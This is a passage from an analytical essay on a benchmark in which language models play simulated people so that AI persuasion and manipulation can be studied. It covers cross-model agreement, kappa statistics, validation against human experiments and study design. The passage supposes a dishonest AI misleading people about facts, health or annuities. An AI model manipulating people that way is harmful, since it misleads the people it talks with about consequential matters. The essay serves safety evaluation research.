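A rank correlation of 1 means that two models put the domains in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The published rates give correlations of about 0.5 between DeepSeek and GPT-5 nano, 0.3 between GPT-5 nano and Qwen, and 0.2 between DeepSeek and Qwen. Politics was near the bottom of all three orders, which may reflect how people behave, but may equally reflect text about stubborn voters in the models' training data, or training that makes models cautious about politics. The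 model that played the person also judged whether the persuasion had succeeded, so some of the disagreement between models could come from the judging.

Agreement on individual replies was weak too. In a separate check, Zhuang and colleagues gave three models the same character, conversation and argument, and recorded whether each one fully accepted the argument. DeepSeek and GPT-5 nano agreed 89.4% of the time, which sounds high. But both nearly always declined, so they would have agreed 88.8% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two judges achieve:

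κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.894 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) ≈ 0.06

Kappa was 0.09 and 0.16 for the other two pairs of models. Even when the same model answered the same argument again, kappa was only between 0.15 and 0.40.

The simulations were much more consistent about methods of persuasion than about domains. The adaptive method had the highest success rate in every domain with all three models. In experiments with people, the ranking of AI models also varied less across two political issues than the size of their effects did. Simulated people may therefore be more useful for finding a model's most effective prompts before a human study than for deciding which domains the study should cover.

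The benchmark also measures correction more than manipulation. Zhuang and colleagues built the topics from fact-checks and official sources, and the persuader tried to get a mistaken character to accept the facts. A dishonest AI would not necessarily do well in a domain with a high success rate, because people who are easy to correct may be hard to mislead.

To check realism, three computer science students rated 400 dialogues, half of them from an older benchmark. They found it easier to recognise the new characters' personal reasons and to see how those reasons shaped the characters' replies. But a character with convincing reasons can still change its mind far more or less readily than a real person would. The adaptive method succeeded with 37% of the characters played by DeepSeek, compared with 89% to 100% on three other benchmarks, so absolute success rates depend heavily on how researchers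 write the characters and define success.

To validate simulations, researchers should compare them with real changes of opinion on the same topics. They could take experiments that cover many issues, have AI models play a similar mix of participants, and publish the predictions before looking at the human results. The simulations should rank topics more accurately than a simple rule, such as predicting the largest shifts where most people initially disagree. They should also predict accurately in a domain that the researchers did not use to adjust them, and for false claims as well as true ones.

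In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. This is some reason for optimism about prediction in general, but those experiments varied in many ways besides topic, and most did not involve conversations. Ranking health topics by how easily a chatbot could mislead people about them may be much harder.

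Noise in the human results also limits how closely any simulation can match them. If true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and researchers measure each with a standard error of 2, a perfect simulation would have an expected correlation of only √(9/13), or 0.83, with the measured effects. If they spread the same participants over ten times as many topics, that falls to √(9/49), or 0.43. Spreading participants over many topics is best for comparing domains, but it gives only rough estimates for checking a simulation topic by topic, so a low correlation would not by itself mean that the simulation was bad.

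Until such tests exist, companies should use simulated people to add topics to a human study, not to remove them. If a simulation overestimated how easily people can be manipulated about annuities, the company would waste some money on an experiment, but if it underestimated this, the topic would go untested and nobody would discover the error. Including a random selection of the topics that scored low in simulation in every human study would catch some of these errors and build up the data needed to validate the simulations.
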